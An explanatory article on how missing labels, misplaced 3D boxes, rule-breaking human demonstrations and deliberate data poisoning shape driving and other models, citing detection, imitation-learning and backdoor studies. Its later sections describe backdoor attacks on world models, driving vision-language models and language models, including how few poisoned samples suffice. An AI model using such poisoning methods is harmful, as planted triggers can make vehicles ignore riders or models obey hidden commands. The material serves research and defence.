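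Now suppose the training data contain ten such pedestrians whom the detector cannot tell apart, and three of them have no box. At a confidence of 0.9, the average loss is:

$$\frac{7 \times 0.105 + 3 \times 2.303}{10} \approx 0.76$$

At a confidence of 0.7, it is lower:

$$\frac{7 \times 0.357 + 3 \times 1.204}{10} \approx 0.61$$

As with the road-worker clips, the average is lowest when p equals the share in the data, which here is the 70% of these pedestrians who have a box. If only two of the ten had a box, the best confidence would be 0.2.

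Driving software normally acts only on detections above a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would still respond to the pedestrians in the first group but ignore those in the second, even though the detector had partly recognised them.

### An experiment that deleted boxes at random

Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, tested how much missing boxes harm a detector. They deleted 30% of the boxes in Pascal VOC, spread evenly across the classes, and trained Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on the rest. Average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a detector ranks real objects above false detections, fell only from 81.3 to 76.8. With half the boxes deleted, it fell to 69.1.

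Deleting a box removes a correct example and adds a false example of background. To separate these effects, the researchers trained another detector on the same reduced data but made it skip the regions around the deleted boxes. With 30% of the boxes deleted, this detector scored 79.3. About 2 points of the original drop in score therefore came from having fewer correct examples, and about 2.5 from training on real objects as background.

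Unlike the image classifiers that learned random labels perfectly, the detector had not memorised the omissions. It scored 84 on its own training images when tested against the full set of boxes. Wu and colleagues point out that it should have scored no more than about 70 if it had learned to treat the deleted 30% of boxes as background.

The researchers explain that average precision changed little because it depends on the order of the detector's scores. Labelled objects scored very high and empty background very low, while objects without a box still scored relatively high. But the gap between the detectors trained on full and reduced labels widened when the researchers raised the confidence threshold. They advise developers to set a separate threshold for each class when boxes are missing.

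Part of this robustness may come from how Faster R-CNN works. Its first stage proposes regions likely to contain an object. This stage trains on a small random sample of background regions drawn from hundreds of thousands, so the sample seldom includes one that closely fits an unlabelled object. Missing boxes affect the second stage much more, because it classifies the proposed regions, which are far fewer and contain most of the real objects.

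The experiment supports the calculation above, in which a group that keeps 70% of its boxes still gets fairly high confidence. It was also a favourable case, because random deletion leaves every kind of object with most of its labels, whereas real omissions are concentrated among small and partly hidden road users.

When omissions cluster in this way, a separate confidence threshold for each class may not be enough. If a model gives nearby pedestrians a confidence of 0.95 and half-hidden ones 0.2, a single pedestrian threshold low enough to keep the half-hidden ones would also let through many false detections, and a car that acted on them would brake unnecessarily.

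Standard training methods such as hard-example mining and focal loss could make the problem worse, because they give more weight to examples that the detector gets wrong. If the detector recognises an unlabelled pedestrian, the detection counts as a large error, so these methods would give more weight to the false "background" label.

Wu and colleagues proposed giving less weight to background regions that overlap little or not at all with a labelled box, since these are most likely to contain an unlabelled object. With 30% of boxes deleted, this raised the score from 76.8 to 78.2, but it could not replace the lost examples.

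### Training on the corrected labels

Retraining on corrected labels tests the effect of the omissions in real driving data more directly. Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on the original labels and again on the corrected ones, then tested each version against both sets.

| Dataset | Change when tested on the new labels | Change when tested on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | +0.4 to +1.5 points | −0.5 to +0.7 points |
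| KITTI | +27.5 to +34.1 points | −36.3 to −44.0 points |

The changes are in average precision, averaged over several thresholds for how closely a box must fit. In Cityscapes, where the corrections were modest, the gains were small. In KITTI, each detector did far better on whichever set of labels resembled its training data. This is strong evidence that detectors learn the habits of the people who labelled their data, including which objects to leave out.

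This is weaker evidence that the corrected labels produce a better detector. KITTI's new labels include objects inside the "don't care" regions, so some of the difference comes from a change in which objects the detectors had to find. Distant objects do not explain all of the difference, because RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 80.2 on large objects in the original test and 44.4 in the new one. The researchers acknowledge that an independent judgement would require a third set of labels or a different task.

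Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from written descriptions, offers a partial check because the researchers did not fine-tune it on KITTI. Its score rose from 29.2 on the original labels to 39.4 on the new ones, presumably because some of its correct detections had counted as false under the original labels. These tests measure agreement with labelled boxes, not whether a car using the detector would brake too late.

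### Boxes ahead of or behind moving vehicles

Even when every road user has a box, a misplaced box can do harm. KITTI's misplaced boxes are 2D outlines, but many driving models learn from 3D boxes, and an error in a 3D box can teach a model that a vehicle is closer or farther away than it is.

*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* examined ten driving sequences from each of three datasets, two public (Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes) and one belonging to the researchers. It found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors arise because a lidar scan typically takes 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres.

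To estimate each object's correct position, the researchers calculated its speed, acceleration and rate of turn over several scans. They used this motion to shift every laser point to where it would have been at the moment chosen for all the boxes in that scan, then moved the box to fit the shifted points. In the Argoverse 2 sequences, the corrected boxes contained 17.5% more of the shifted points than the original boxes.

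The errors were mainly along the direction of travel. Three standard deviations of the error came to 1.36 metres lengthwise and 0.55 metres sideways in Argoverse 2, and 2.54 and 1.19 metres in MAN TruckScenes. Errors grew with an object's speed but not with its distance, so nearby vehicles, which usually matter most for safety, had errors as large as distant ones. The Argoverse 2 sequences were the ten with the highest average speeds, so these figures probably overstate the error in ordinary city traffic.

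Argoverse 2 boxes tended to lie ahead of the vehicle, because the dataset's laser points were recorded after the chosen moment, while boxes in the other two datasets tended to lie behind. Errors in one direction do not cancel out, so a detector trained on Argoverse 2 could learn to place fast vehicles slightly too far forward, and a test with the same kind of error would count that as correct.

The researchers added random errors of a similar size to the Argoverse 2 validation labels and tested an existing detector against the altered labels. Its average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop almost twice as large as its 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector. Errors of this size can therefore distort a ranking of models, but the researchers did not retrain a model, so the effect on what a detector learns remains untested.

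### Why searching by loss misses many errors

Checking every image by hand is expensive, so researchers have tried using a detector's loss to find bad labels. In this method, called loss inspection, a trained detector processes the images, and software calculates the loss between each detection and the existing labels. The software then ranks the detections by loss, and people review those with the highest. The unlabelled pedestrian in the earlier example, detected with a confidence of 0.9, had a loss of 2.30, so she would rank near the top.

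The method works best when an omission is an isolated mistake. If eight of ten similar pedestrians have no box and the detector has learned a confidence of 0.2, the loss for each omission is only 0.22, so a reviewer may never reach them. A bad label also has a low loss if the network has memorised it. Conversely, a detector that mistakes a statue for a pedestrian produces a high loss even though the label is right.

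Some errors are missing from the list because the detector proposes no box for them. In the pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues looked for 330 known errors involving people at least 25 pixels tall. The YOLOX detector missed 44% of them and Cascade R-CNN missed 21%. With smaller and less certain cases included, the detectors missed up to 66%. They rarely proposed boxes for small pedestrians because few were labelled in the training data, so the missing labels also made the errors harder to find.

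The larger audit compared several search methods on real errors. On KITTI's loose count, loss inspection at its best setting found 25% of the errors, and 21% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. On Cityscapes, it found 41% of the errors, and 19% of its flags were correct. On KITTI's strict count, which contains the clearest mistakes, it found 14%, and about 5% of its flags were correct.

A much simpler method, which sorted every detection that matched no original label by the detector's confidence, did better on the loose count. It found 62% of the errors in KITTI, and 57% of its flags were right. The comparison is uneven, because loss inspection used Cascade R-CNN, trained on each dataset, while the simpler method used Grounding DINO. This may partly explain the result, since a model that has not trained on a dataset's labels has not learned from them to ignore the objects they omit.

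Penquitt and colleagues note that earlier work had tested methods for finding label errors mostly on artificial errors, where the methods performed well. These errors are probably easier to find if researchers scatter them at random, because the detector can still learn from many similar objects with correct labels.

People must still decide whether each flagged box is an error. In the pedestrian study, low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. The cheapest procedure, which asked 11 workers only whether the box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors. The researchers got better results by asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and by collecting extra answers where workers disagreed. The full procedure, including drawing the boxes, took about four minutes of work per box.

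## Tesla: drivers and labellers who set aside traffic rules

Recorded driving is harder to check than image labels. An auditor can find an unlabelled pedestrian by looking at the image again, but a recorded path accurately shows what the driver did, so somebody has to decide whether other cars should copy it. Tesla makes this decision for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. The public evidence on how it does so comes from former employees, company statements and a recall filing, and does not include the training data.

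### What Tesla says it trains on

Much of Tesla's data comes from its customers' cars. Electrek quoted Elon Musk, the chief executive, as saying that a driver who acts at an intersection is "effectively labeling" reality. A model that copied every customer would learn their bad habits along with their good ones, but the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff said that the company uses human driving only when people "handled a situation well", according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk that an owners' forum reproduces as *Cars that learn from humans*. Labellers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

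Tesla's more recent statements are similar. *Article 39*, a document supporting its request for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules, describes a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla presents the car's handling of traffic rules as emerging from this imitation. It also employs trained operators to produce training data by driving manually, in a programme it calls Golden Manual. They have driven about 1.95 million miles in Europe.

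These accounts are first-hand, but they come from a company with a product to sell, and neither covers how graders should treat a smooth but illegal manoeuvre. A passenger may well give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through an empty junction. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign and 40 stop. If graders accept 80% of the rolling clips but only 60% of the stops, because some stops are abrupt, they keep 48 rolling clips and 24 stops. Grading has then raised the violation's share of the clips from 60% to 67%.

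### What the labellers described

In 2024, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla labellers. Seven said Tesla at times took a relaxed view of road rules, according to a passage Quartz quotes from the report. Some said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey them. One former worker described a "driver-first mentality" and said the aim was a car that drove like a human. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* repeats the claim but relies on the same interviews, so it adds no independent support. Neither the Quartz article nor the InsideEVs article includes a reply from Tesla.

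The interviews are reasonable evidence that some labellers received this instruction, but they do not show how many clips it affected, how long it was in force or whether any car later made an illegal turn because of it. Labellers may also have made honest mistakes, because one workflow could include clips from several countries with different road rules.

If labellers ignore a sign, the effect depends on the software. In a modular pipeline, the planner may receive no information about the sign. An end-to-end network still receives the sign in its camera images and could learn its meaning from drivers who obey it, but only if training teaches it to distinguish junctions with the sign from those without.

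In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 clips of drivers who reach a red light and want to turn right, 1,000 of them at junctions with a "No Turn on Red" sign. Drivers turn on red in 90% of the clips without the sign and 10% of those with it, which makes 8,100 + 100 = 8,200 turns. A network that treats all the junctions alike learns an 82% chance of turning. It would therefore break the rule 82% of the time at junctions with the sign, compared with 10% for the drivers it learned from.

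In May 2026, Reuters published a second set of interviews, with nine former labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Five former employees said clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode. Another reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

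The speeding clips show the software driving after training, so they reflect what the model had already learned or what its settings allowed. They do not show whether it learned to speed from recordings of human drivers. Tesla also chose to offer "Mad Max" as a product, and may have intended some of the speeding.

In the interviews, five former labellers described teams that worked specifically on school buses, which have also caused trouble for Waymo's driverless taxis. Four former employees said that managers often started projects to correct failures in response to news reports or social media posts. Work on railway crossings followed reports of Teslas failing to stop at them, and work on glare followed a video in which sunlight reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. InsideEVs mentions an earlier Business Insider report, which claimed that labellers had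 to prioritise problems experienced by Musk and by people who posted videos of their drives.

If these accounts are right, publicity influences which rare situations get extra training. An equally dangerous failure that nobody films could remain uncorrected for longer.

Reuters did not see the videos, and labellers saw only the clips assigned to them, so their accounts cannot show how often the incidents they described happened. Several people agreed on the claims about priorities, which makes those claims more credible than the reports of extreme speeds, each of which came from one person. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

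### A rolling stop that engineers designed

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 US cars because FSD could pass through all-way stops without stopping. In its recall filing, Tesla attributed this to something other than the model learning the habit from human drivers, who often do the same.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, describes "rolling stop" as a feature designed to let the car cross at up to 5.6 mph. It worked only if seven conditions held:

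- The feature was enabled in the FSD profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The system detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020. It met the regulator twice in January 2022, decided on a recall on 20 January and planned to disable the feature with an over-the-air software update. The filing lists no known crashes or injuries. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, but Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues".

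The recall therefore shows engineers choosing to break a traffic rule under conditions they had written down. If a network had learned rolling stops from recordings, engineers would have had no list of conditions to inspect and probably no single feature to turn off. They would have had to retrain the model or add a rule to override it.

Fortune (2023) reported that a larger recall a year later covered 362,758 cars, and that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour included incomplete stops at stop signs and driving straight on from turn-only lanes. These examples do not show what caused the behaviour either. Both recalls came before Tesla switched FSD to a single neural network in version 12.

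Tesla's later tests in six European cities did use a learned driving model. FSD passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%, compared with 99.2% of tests at intersections. A test failed if the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or prevent a violation. Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. Learned rolling stops could explain some of the 191 failures, as could late detection of signs, but the published totals do not separate the two.

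### Common and rare violations

Suppose that at quiet junctions 70% of recorded drivers roll through a stop sign at 5 mph and 30% stop. As with the road-worker clips, a model that averages the recorded speeds would cross at 3.5 mph, while one that picks the most common action would cross at 5 mph. If nearly all drivers stop when pedestrians are nearby, the model can also learn to stop for pedestrians. It would then behave much like Tesla's designed feature, but nobody would have set its speed limit or decided how close a pedestrian had to be for the car to stop.

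In this example, the drivers who obey the law are the anomaly. More data from similar drivers would not help, and a search for unusual clips would pick out the complete stops instead of the violations. To find the violations, someone has to compare the recordings with the traffic rule.

If three drivers in 1,000 make an illegal U-turn at an ordinary junction, the other 997 outweigh them, and a search for unusual paths may find all three. A model is more likely to learn the illegal turn at a junction that appears in only a handful of recordings, where one such turn could be the model's only example. More data can correct this error if most of the new drivers obey the rule.

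### What noisy demonstrations do to the average

Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, analyse how good and poor demonstrations combine in imitation learning for robots. They start from squared error. For one situation, let a be the model's action and μ the average of the demonstrated actions. The expected loss then has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (a-\mu)^2 + \bar{\sigma}^2$$

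Training can reduce the first part to zero by moving a to μ. The second part is the variance of the demonstrated actions, which measures how much the demonstrators disagree. No model can remove this variance, which the researchers call the noise floor.

Now suppose that a fraction α of the demonstrations is clean, with variance σ<sub>c</sub>², and the rest is noisy, with a larger variance σ<sub>n</sub>². If both groups have the same average action, the noise floor is:

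$$\bar{\sigma}^2 = \alpha\sigma_c^2 + (1-\alpha)\sigma_n^2$$

On a hypothetical road with a 30 mph limit, 80% of drivers are steady and 20% are erratic. Both groups average 30 mph, with a standard deviation of 1 mph for the steady drivers and 4 mph for the erratic ones. The overall variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4. The erratic drivers account for 3.2 of that 4, or 80% of the noise. The model still learns the right speed, but the noise means it needs more data to find the average.

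Drivers who break a rule usually aim at a different action, and the formula above leaves this out. Kulkarni and colleagues note that a difference in averages adds another term. By the standard formula for the variance of a mixture, the extra term is:

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)(\mu_c-\mu_n)^2$$

If the erratic drivers average 40 mph, the 10 mph gap between the two groups' averages adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 10² = 16 to the variance, bringing it to 20. The model's speed also rises, to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32 mph. Filtering out the erratic group would lower the variance to 1 and return the speed to 30 mph.

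The same filter can do harm when most drivers speed. Suppose 90% of drivers average 38 mph and 10% average 30 mph, with speeds varying by the same amount within each group.

| Drivers on a 30 mph road | Learned speed | Variance | Learned speed after removing the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% steady at 30 mph, 20% erratic around 30 mph | 30 mph | 4 | 30 mph |
| 80% steady at 30 mph, 20% erratic around 40 mph | 32 mph | 20 | 30 mph |
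| 10% steady at 30 mph, 90% steady at 38 mph | 37.2 mph | 6.76 | 38 mph |

In the last row, the filter removes the smaller group, and with it every driver who kept to the limit. The data still look much cleaner, because the variance falls from 6.76 to 1.

### Experiments on filtering demonstrations

Recent experiments show that filtering can help a great deal when most demonstrations are good. The three described here all used real or simulated robots, and none involved driving.

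*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to save the useful parts of flawed recordings. It first finds recordings that differ from the majority. It then divides every recording into subtasks, such as picking up an object and closing a drawer, and discards the subtasks that differ most from those in the good recordings. The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm that had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close the drawer. The training data consisted of 40 good demonstrations and 20 in which the researchers imitated common user errors.

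A model trained on all 60 demonstrations completed the full task in 15% of trials, and filtering raised this to 70%. A model trained on only the 40 good demonstrations also scored 15%, so removing bad examples cannot by itself account for the improvement. The salvaged subtasks may have helped, and each 15% figure comes from only 20 trials. The benefit was smaller across four simulated tasks, where average success rose from 65% to 73%.

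Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, repaired noisy data as well as filtering it. They added random noise to simulated robot recordings, treated the most typical half of the data as clean and trained a network on that half to correct most of the rest. A robot arm's success rate at picking up an object rose from 44% to 91%. When they treated only the most typical 30% as clean, it fell to 3%, which suggests that too strict a filter can do more damage than the noise.

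Both methods assume that most of the data are good. Sojib and colleagues warn that a model is more likely to learn undesirable behaviour if poor demonstrations dominate. That warning applies to roads where most drivers speed slightly or make rolling stops.

Kulkarni and colleagues judge the quality of demonstrations by their smoothness. A robot arm that learned to push a block from the smoothest 100 of 200 demonstrations succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 68% when it learned from all 200 and an average of 59% when it learned from random sets of 100. Choosing the right demonstrations mattered more than having many of them. But the researchers acknowledge that a smooth demonstration can be a poor one. In driving, a rolling stop is smoother than a full stop, so filtering by smoothness could favour the violation.

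A developer could instead compare each recorded path with speed limits, signs and signals. This would catch common violations, but it needs accurate data on the rules, and most signal states in the original Waymo motion data were missing or unknown. It would also flag a driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a fallen scooter, so someone would still have to review the flagged paths.

### Is it safer to drive like everyone else?

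The main argument for copying human habits is that other road users expect them. A car that keeps strictly to the speed limit on a fast road may cause drivers behind it to brake or overtake. Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, so that its speed suits the surrounding traffic.

As evidence, Tesla analysed 708 random moments when cars in its European test fleet were exceeding the detected speed limit. After it excluded low speeds, 680 remained. In 668 of these (98%), the Tesla was no faster than the median speed of nearby traffic, and in the other 12 it was no faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

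This supports the claim that FSD rarely outpaces other traffic, but Tesla included only moments when at least one vehicle was ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. That excluded speeding on empty roads. A car also cannot go much faster than the one ahead for long, so some of the match in speed was inevitable. The study did not measure crashes.

Tesla reports separately that FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It cautions that these comparisons do not show that FSD caused the difference, since they do not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and drivers choose when to use FSD. Reuters criticised a different comparison, in which Tesla compared airbag crashes in its own cars with a national count that included less severe crashes. Counting crashes of similar severity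 in both groups reduced Tesla's claimed tenfold advantage to about threefold, without correcting for other flaws.

Even if FSD reliably crashed less overall, that would not settle whether breaking traffic rules is safer. FSD might avoid crashes because it never looks at a phone, and might avoid even more if it drove slower. Settling the question would require a comparison of similar trips with and without the rule-breaking, which Tesla's figures do not include.

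The argument is strongest for modest speeding on a motorway, where a large difference in speed between vehicles can itself be dangerous. It is weaker on a street with pedestrians, who don't benefit when a car keeps pace with the one ahead. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking from 40 mph takes about 78% more distance than braking from 30 mph. The argument hardly applies to a "No Turn on Red" sign, because a driver waiting at the front of a queue has no moving traffic to match.

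Such a sign may be there because of a hazard that is rarely present, such as a cyclist hidden by a bend. Most drivers who ignore the sign will not crash, and their recordings will look like competent driving. Suppose that turning illegally raises the risk of a crash from one in a million to one in 100,000. A labeller who reviewed 1,000 illegal turns would still have a 99% chance of seeing no crash, and could reasonably grade every turn as well handled.

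## Anomalies planted on purpose in driving data

Outsiders cannot measure how Tesla's training data affected its cars. Researchers who study data poisoning avoid this problem by adding the bad examples themselves. They usually aim to expose a security risk, but they also measure how a model responds to a known quantity of bad examples.

### A video model that learned to leave out a rider

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The model, VaViM, takes four frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next four. A second network, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of that future. If VaViM predicts that an oncoming rider will stay in view, VaVAM can plan to avoid the rider.

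The researchers further trained an existing version of VaViM on 28,130 clips from nuScenes. In the poisoned clips, a delivery rider in yellow approaches in the first four frames and is absent from the next four, which serve as the label. The researchers compared three versions with nominal poisoning rates of 0%, 2.5% and 5%. The two higher rates came to 853 and 1,707 clips in each pass through the data, or about 3% and 6% of the training clips. VaVAM learned only from correct recordings of driving.

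The researchers then showed each version new scenes in which the yellow rider appeared in all four input frames and the right response was to slow down, give way or stop.

| Poisoned share | Rider missing from all four predicted frames | Planner keeps going | Both | Path error in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 37.2 |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 33.7 |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 33.8 |

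The path error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of ten paths that VaVAM proposed. This error was slightly lower after poisoning, but the difference may be no more than variation between training runs. VaViM's predicted pictures of ordinary scenes also scored slightly better after poisoning.

Even the unpoisoned model missed the rider in nearly a fifth of the scenes. The poison therefore accounts for about 67 percentage points of the 86% miss rate at the lower dose, and about 74 points of the 93% at the higher one.

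The planner became unsafe although its own training data contained no errors, so an audit of the recorded paths in that data would have found nothing wrong. Checking VaViM's predicted video would not have caught every failure either. At the 2.5% dose, the rider stayed in at least one predicted frame in 13.8% of scenes, and the figures imply that the planner kept going in all of them (83.8 − 70.0 = 13.8). This may be because the rider vanished from some of the four frames, or because VaViM's internal representation lost information that the predicted frames still showed.

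The error also seems to have spread to similar road users. In the model with the higher dose, a rider in blue vanished in 34.2% of scenes and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. Shuai and colleagues conclude that the model learned a specific association, because these rates are far below the 92.5% for the yellow rider. But the rates are also about twice the 18.8% for the yellow rider in the unpoisoned model. Without results for the blue rider and the yellow bicycle from an unpoisoned model, it is unclear how many of these disappearances the poison caused.

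The experiment covered one pair of networks and one kind of rider. It was an open-loop test, so it did not measure collisions. A plan could count as "going" if it continued forward by just 1.0 (presumably a metre), so the count might include cars that were slowing down. The test may have used only 80 scenes, since all but one of the rates in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 80. If so, chance could explain the difference between the two doses, but not the gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned models.

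### A model that answers questions about driving

In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) poisoned two sizes of DriveVLM, a vision-language model that takes images from a car's six cameras and a written question, and replies in text. The trigger had one part in the street scene and another in the question, and the poisoned examples paired it with an answer the researchers chose.

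| Poisoned share | Smaller model gives the planted answer | Larger model gives the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

Without the trigger, the models gave the planted answer to at most 0.56% of questions. The success rates are all multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 test questions, so one answer may have changed a result by five percentage points.

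Poisoning probably left performance on ordinary questions roughly the same, although Wang and colleagues report that it improved. In the smaller model, a score for words shared with a reference answer rose from 62.0 to between 63.5 and 65.5. But two other scores for similarity to the reference fell slightly in both models, one of them from 72.0 to about 70.1 in the smaller model.

Most of the effect came from the wording of the question. Used alone, the part of the trigger in the street scene worked in an average of 30% of tests on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, while the part in the question worked in 85% and 95%. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how a car would respond to an unusual object on the road. DriveVLM also only answered questions in these tests and did not steer a car.

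Other kinds of driving model are vulnerable too. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) planted false associations in four lane-detection models. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) reports similar effects in five end-to-end driving agents, triggered by how nearby vehicles moved.

### Why performance on ordinary scenes stays the same

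Suppose that a fraction f of the training clips contain the trigger. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$L = (1-f)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + f\,L_{\text{trigger}}$$

If the network can recognise the trigger, it can reduce the second part without increasing the first. Training on clips with no yellow rider does not correct the error, because a model that erases yellow riders fits those clips as well as one that does not.

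Ordinary test scenes don't reveal the error for the same reason, and a few scenes with the rider would hardly change the average failure rate. If one test scene in 10,000 contains the yellow rider and poisoning raises the failure rate in those scenes from 18.8% to 92.5%, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.007 percentage points.

Language models show the same pattern. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) compared poisoned and unpoisoned models that write computer commands. The two groups performed equally well on ordinary requests at every stage of training, and in the main test the poisoned models never produced the harmful command without the trigger.

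### Whether the number or the proportion of bad examples matters

Even a very large dataset may not cancel the effect of a few hundred bad recordings. The largest test of this used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally received more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

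The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

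The evidence from images is less clear. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained models on captioned pictures and tried to make them misclassify one chosen image. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned examples among 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million. It was less effective in the larger dataset even with five times as many poisoned examples, which made up the same proportion of the data. The two datasets also differed in content, so size may not be the only reason.

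Experiments with robot arms provide stronger evidence that clean data can suppress a planted error. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that convert camera images and instructions into arm movements. The poisoned demonstrations, 1% of the data, showed the arm doing a different task from the one instructed when an extra object was present. With the better of two earlier attack methods, the arm completed the planted task in only 15.5% of trials on average.

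Huang and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to clean demonstrations. In ordinary training, the gradients from clean and poisoned examples conflicted in 68% of comparisons, meaning a step that reduced the loss on one tended to increase it on the other. Clean examples dominated the updates because there were far more of them.

Difficulty in learning the trigger was also an obstacle, perhaps a greater one than conflict with clean data. In one set of tests, changes to training that reduced the conflict raised completion of the planted task from 68.8% to 86.4%. With a trigger that the model learned less easily, completion reached only 20.4% under the same changes.

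Clean data also did more to prevent the planted task than to protect the original one. Under the two earlier attack methods, poisoned robot arms failed their instructed task in 70% to 94% of trials with the extra object in view, averaged by model and method. Unpoisoned arms failed in 6% to 32%. In the trials that the researchers broke down by stage, poisoned arms nearly always approached the planted object but often failed to lift, release or place it properly.

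### Which result carries over to driving

The two findings are compatible because the clean data were different. Most of the extra text in the language-model study was unrelated to the planted behaviour. In the fine-tuning test, Souly and colleagues also trained the model to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger, but they kept these equal in number to the poisoned examples and increased only the unrelated data. The robot arm's clean demonstrations showed similar scenes and the same kind of instruction as the poisoned ones but required a different movement.

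Driving datasets contain both kinds of clean data. Like the unrelated text, another million clips of motorway traffic would do little to correct a model that erases riders in city streets, just as such clips made no difference in the road-worker example. So, as with language models, a tiny proportion of bad driving data is not necessarily safe. The figure of 250 documents can't be applied to driving data, because a document and a driving clip are too different to compare.

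Clips of other oncoming riders on similar streets are more like the robot arm's clean demonstrations. They train the model to keep riders in the predicted scene, and they may suppress an error if the model can barely tell the affected riders from the others.

This protection is probably weaker for driving than for a robot arm. To complete the planted task, the arm had to approach, grasp, carry and place an object, while a car can cause a crash just by failing to brake. The robot arms rarely completed the planted tasks but often failed at their original ones, and that failure rate is the better guide to the danger on the road.

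*BadDreamer* cannot show whether the number of poisoned clips matters or their proportion. It kept the total number of training clips fixed, so doubling the proportion of poisoned clips also doubled their number. To separate the two, the researchers would have to keep the 853 poisoned clips and add, say, ten times as much clean driving.

### Clean data that make the error stronger

Clean data can even strengthen a planted error. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they added the patch to new images of these four digits, the network labelled 9.8% of them "7".

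They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, and the figure rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the other four digits, it fell to 6.2%. In the original data, either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 could have explained the false label. The clean images of those digits ruled out the shapes, so the network learned to link the patch to "7" and did so on other digits too.

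Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple statistical model. The strength S of the planted behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here n<sub>p</sub> is the number of poisoned examples and n<sub>c</sub> the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they match except for the trigger. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, S is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

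The researchers present this as a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why enough poisoned examples can work without any clean data. It also does not cover very sparse poisoning. In an experiment with language models, adding clean data weakened the effect again once training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example.

Something similar could happen with natural mistakes in driving data. For example, the only recordings from one crossing might show drivers failing to give way in the rain. A model might link the mistake to the crossing, to the rain or to both. If the developer adds dry-weather recordings in which drivers give way there, the model learns not to link the mistake to the crossing. It then gives way there in dry weather but may still fail to do so in the rain, perhaps at other crossings too.

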